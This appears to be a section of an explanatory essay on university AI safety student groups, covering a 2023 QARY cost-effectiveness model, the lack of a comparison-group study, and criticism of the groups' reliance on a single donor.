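### A cost-effectiveness estimate from 2023

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, tried to put a number on the counterfactual effect of student programmes. Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The expected number for each participant is

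QARYs = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) · R(t) · P(t) · D(t) · K(t) dt

S is the value of the person's likely job relative to a scientist's, and A is their ability. Over a 60-year period, L is the time they spend on research, R is the relevance of their topic, P is their productivity, D is the discount for work done later, and K is the chance that they are still in AI. A programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it.

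In a simple example, ten students each have a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and would then work for 58 years. If the programme changes only their topic, from an irrelevant one to a relevant one, it adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total.

By the full calculation, a student group modelled on HAIST, MAIA and their Stanford counterpart would produce 50 QARYs on a budget of $350,000, or about 140 per million dollars. The figure per million dollars was 340 for undergraduate research stipends, 170 for funding an established scientist directly, and 19 for the ML Safety Scholars course.

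These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they were fragile from the start. The model's makers called their assumptions "first-pass guesses". The group's estimated benefit rose from 170 to 980 QARYs when they allowed for ability and relevance, then fell to 50 when they allowed for productivity, people leaving AI and the discount for later work. Reasonable disagreement about which topics matter could change the result a thousandfold. A reader asked which inputs came from evidence and which from the centre's own views. This matters because the model depends on what students would have done without the programme, which nobody had measured. The budget may also be out of date. If it was split evenly, the October 2024 grant gave AISST and MAIA $585,000 each, so unless it had to last about 20 months, they were spending more than the model assumed.

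The model's results depend heavily on how much it discounts later research. It reduces the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, so work done ten years from now counts for about a tenth as much as work done today. The student group ranked first among the student programmes under a very high discount rate, because it included PhD students who would start producing research soon, but it tied for last under a very low one.

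People in the field still disagree about how much priority to give beginners. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* would already give them less, since AI systems may overtake them as researchers before they finish training. Another replied that most of the value of people in AI safety does not come from their research. Kairos once expected its best participants to need one to three years to become useful and now estimates five to nine months. But that estimate covers only those it considers most promising, and some of them saved time by dropping out of university, which is a serious loss for a student if the forecast is wrong.

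### The missing comparison group

No published study seems to have compared members of a university AI safety group with similar students who did not join one. The nearest equivalent is a study of AI Safety Camp, a separate programme in which newcomers try out research. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* accounted for participants who said they were already heading into the field. Assuming the camp changed the course of nobody who ignored the survey, it converted 4 of 249 people, or 1.6%. Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable of its estimates and expected 5–10% in future. These figures rely on participants' own accounts of what they would otherwise have done, but they are far lower than the success stories suggest.

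A better study would not be very hard to run. AISST turns away about half of its applicants, and Georgia Tech accepted only 58 of 150 for its autumn 2025 technical fellowship. Its organisers admit that selection is noisy and that they missed several great applicants. They could choose among borderline applicants by lottery, then compare what those accepted and those rejected were doing two years later. One campus would have too few people for a clear answer, since the difference might be only five careers against three, but Kairos could pool results from dozens of groups. It is already building a shared database of participants, which it hopes to use to track the programmes' impact.

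### Donor money and elite students

Outside critics have focused more on who funds the groups than on whether they work. The Post reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars preparing people to work on the dangers of AI. Open Philanthropy's fellowship offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, was married to a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies where people trained in AI safety might find work.

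The most serious version of the criticism applies even if advanced AI is dangerous. A student could hear the arguments in a reading group, discuss them at a retreat and apply for a job at a nonprofit, all funded by the same donor. If many bright students come to agree under those conditions, their agreement is weak evidence that the arguments are sound, and those who disagree have good reason to leave quietly. Recruiting at a few elite universities also means that a narrow set of people decides which dangers deserve attention.

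The Post's interviewees also said the movement had too few outside checks. Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford course on human extinction, said that authors posted papers on the movement's own forums and revised them in response to comments, so that "the academic world is being cut out". Stanford's student group proposed in its founding plan to avoid "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, said the conversation had been "hijacked", and she and other AI ethicists argued that the movement drew attention away from present harms such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. A later academic paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, found that the movement's ideas remained influential despite such critiques.

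Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that algorithmic racism also deserved a robust response, and that both it and the longer-term risks come from systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. The foundation had chosen the longer-term risks because others neglected them for being speculative, as they had once neglected pandemics. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded the Stanford group, said he understood why some people found the movement cultish, but thought the subject was really important.

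Levine's answer fairly defends the choice of cause but does not address the worry about independent judgement. The groups have since become less cut off from universities, however. AISST's members have published at major academic conferences, including the main one on fairness and accountability in computing, and Ezell wrote a paper with a Harvard professor of government who is not a member. At Georgia Tech, more than six faculty members have agreed verbally to contribute to an AI safety research centre. The most awkward payments also seem to have ended, since Pathfinder mentions stipends only for graduate students.

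The groups still depend on one donor. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave out more than $150 million in 2025, and most groups now receive its money through Kairos. A student considering starting a group at a university without one may well hear first from the Seeding Initiative, which Kairos also funds.
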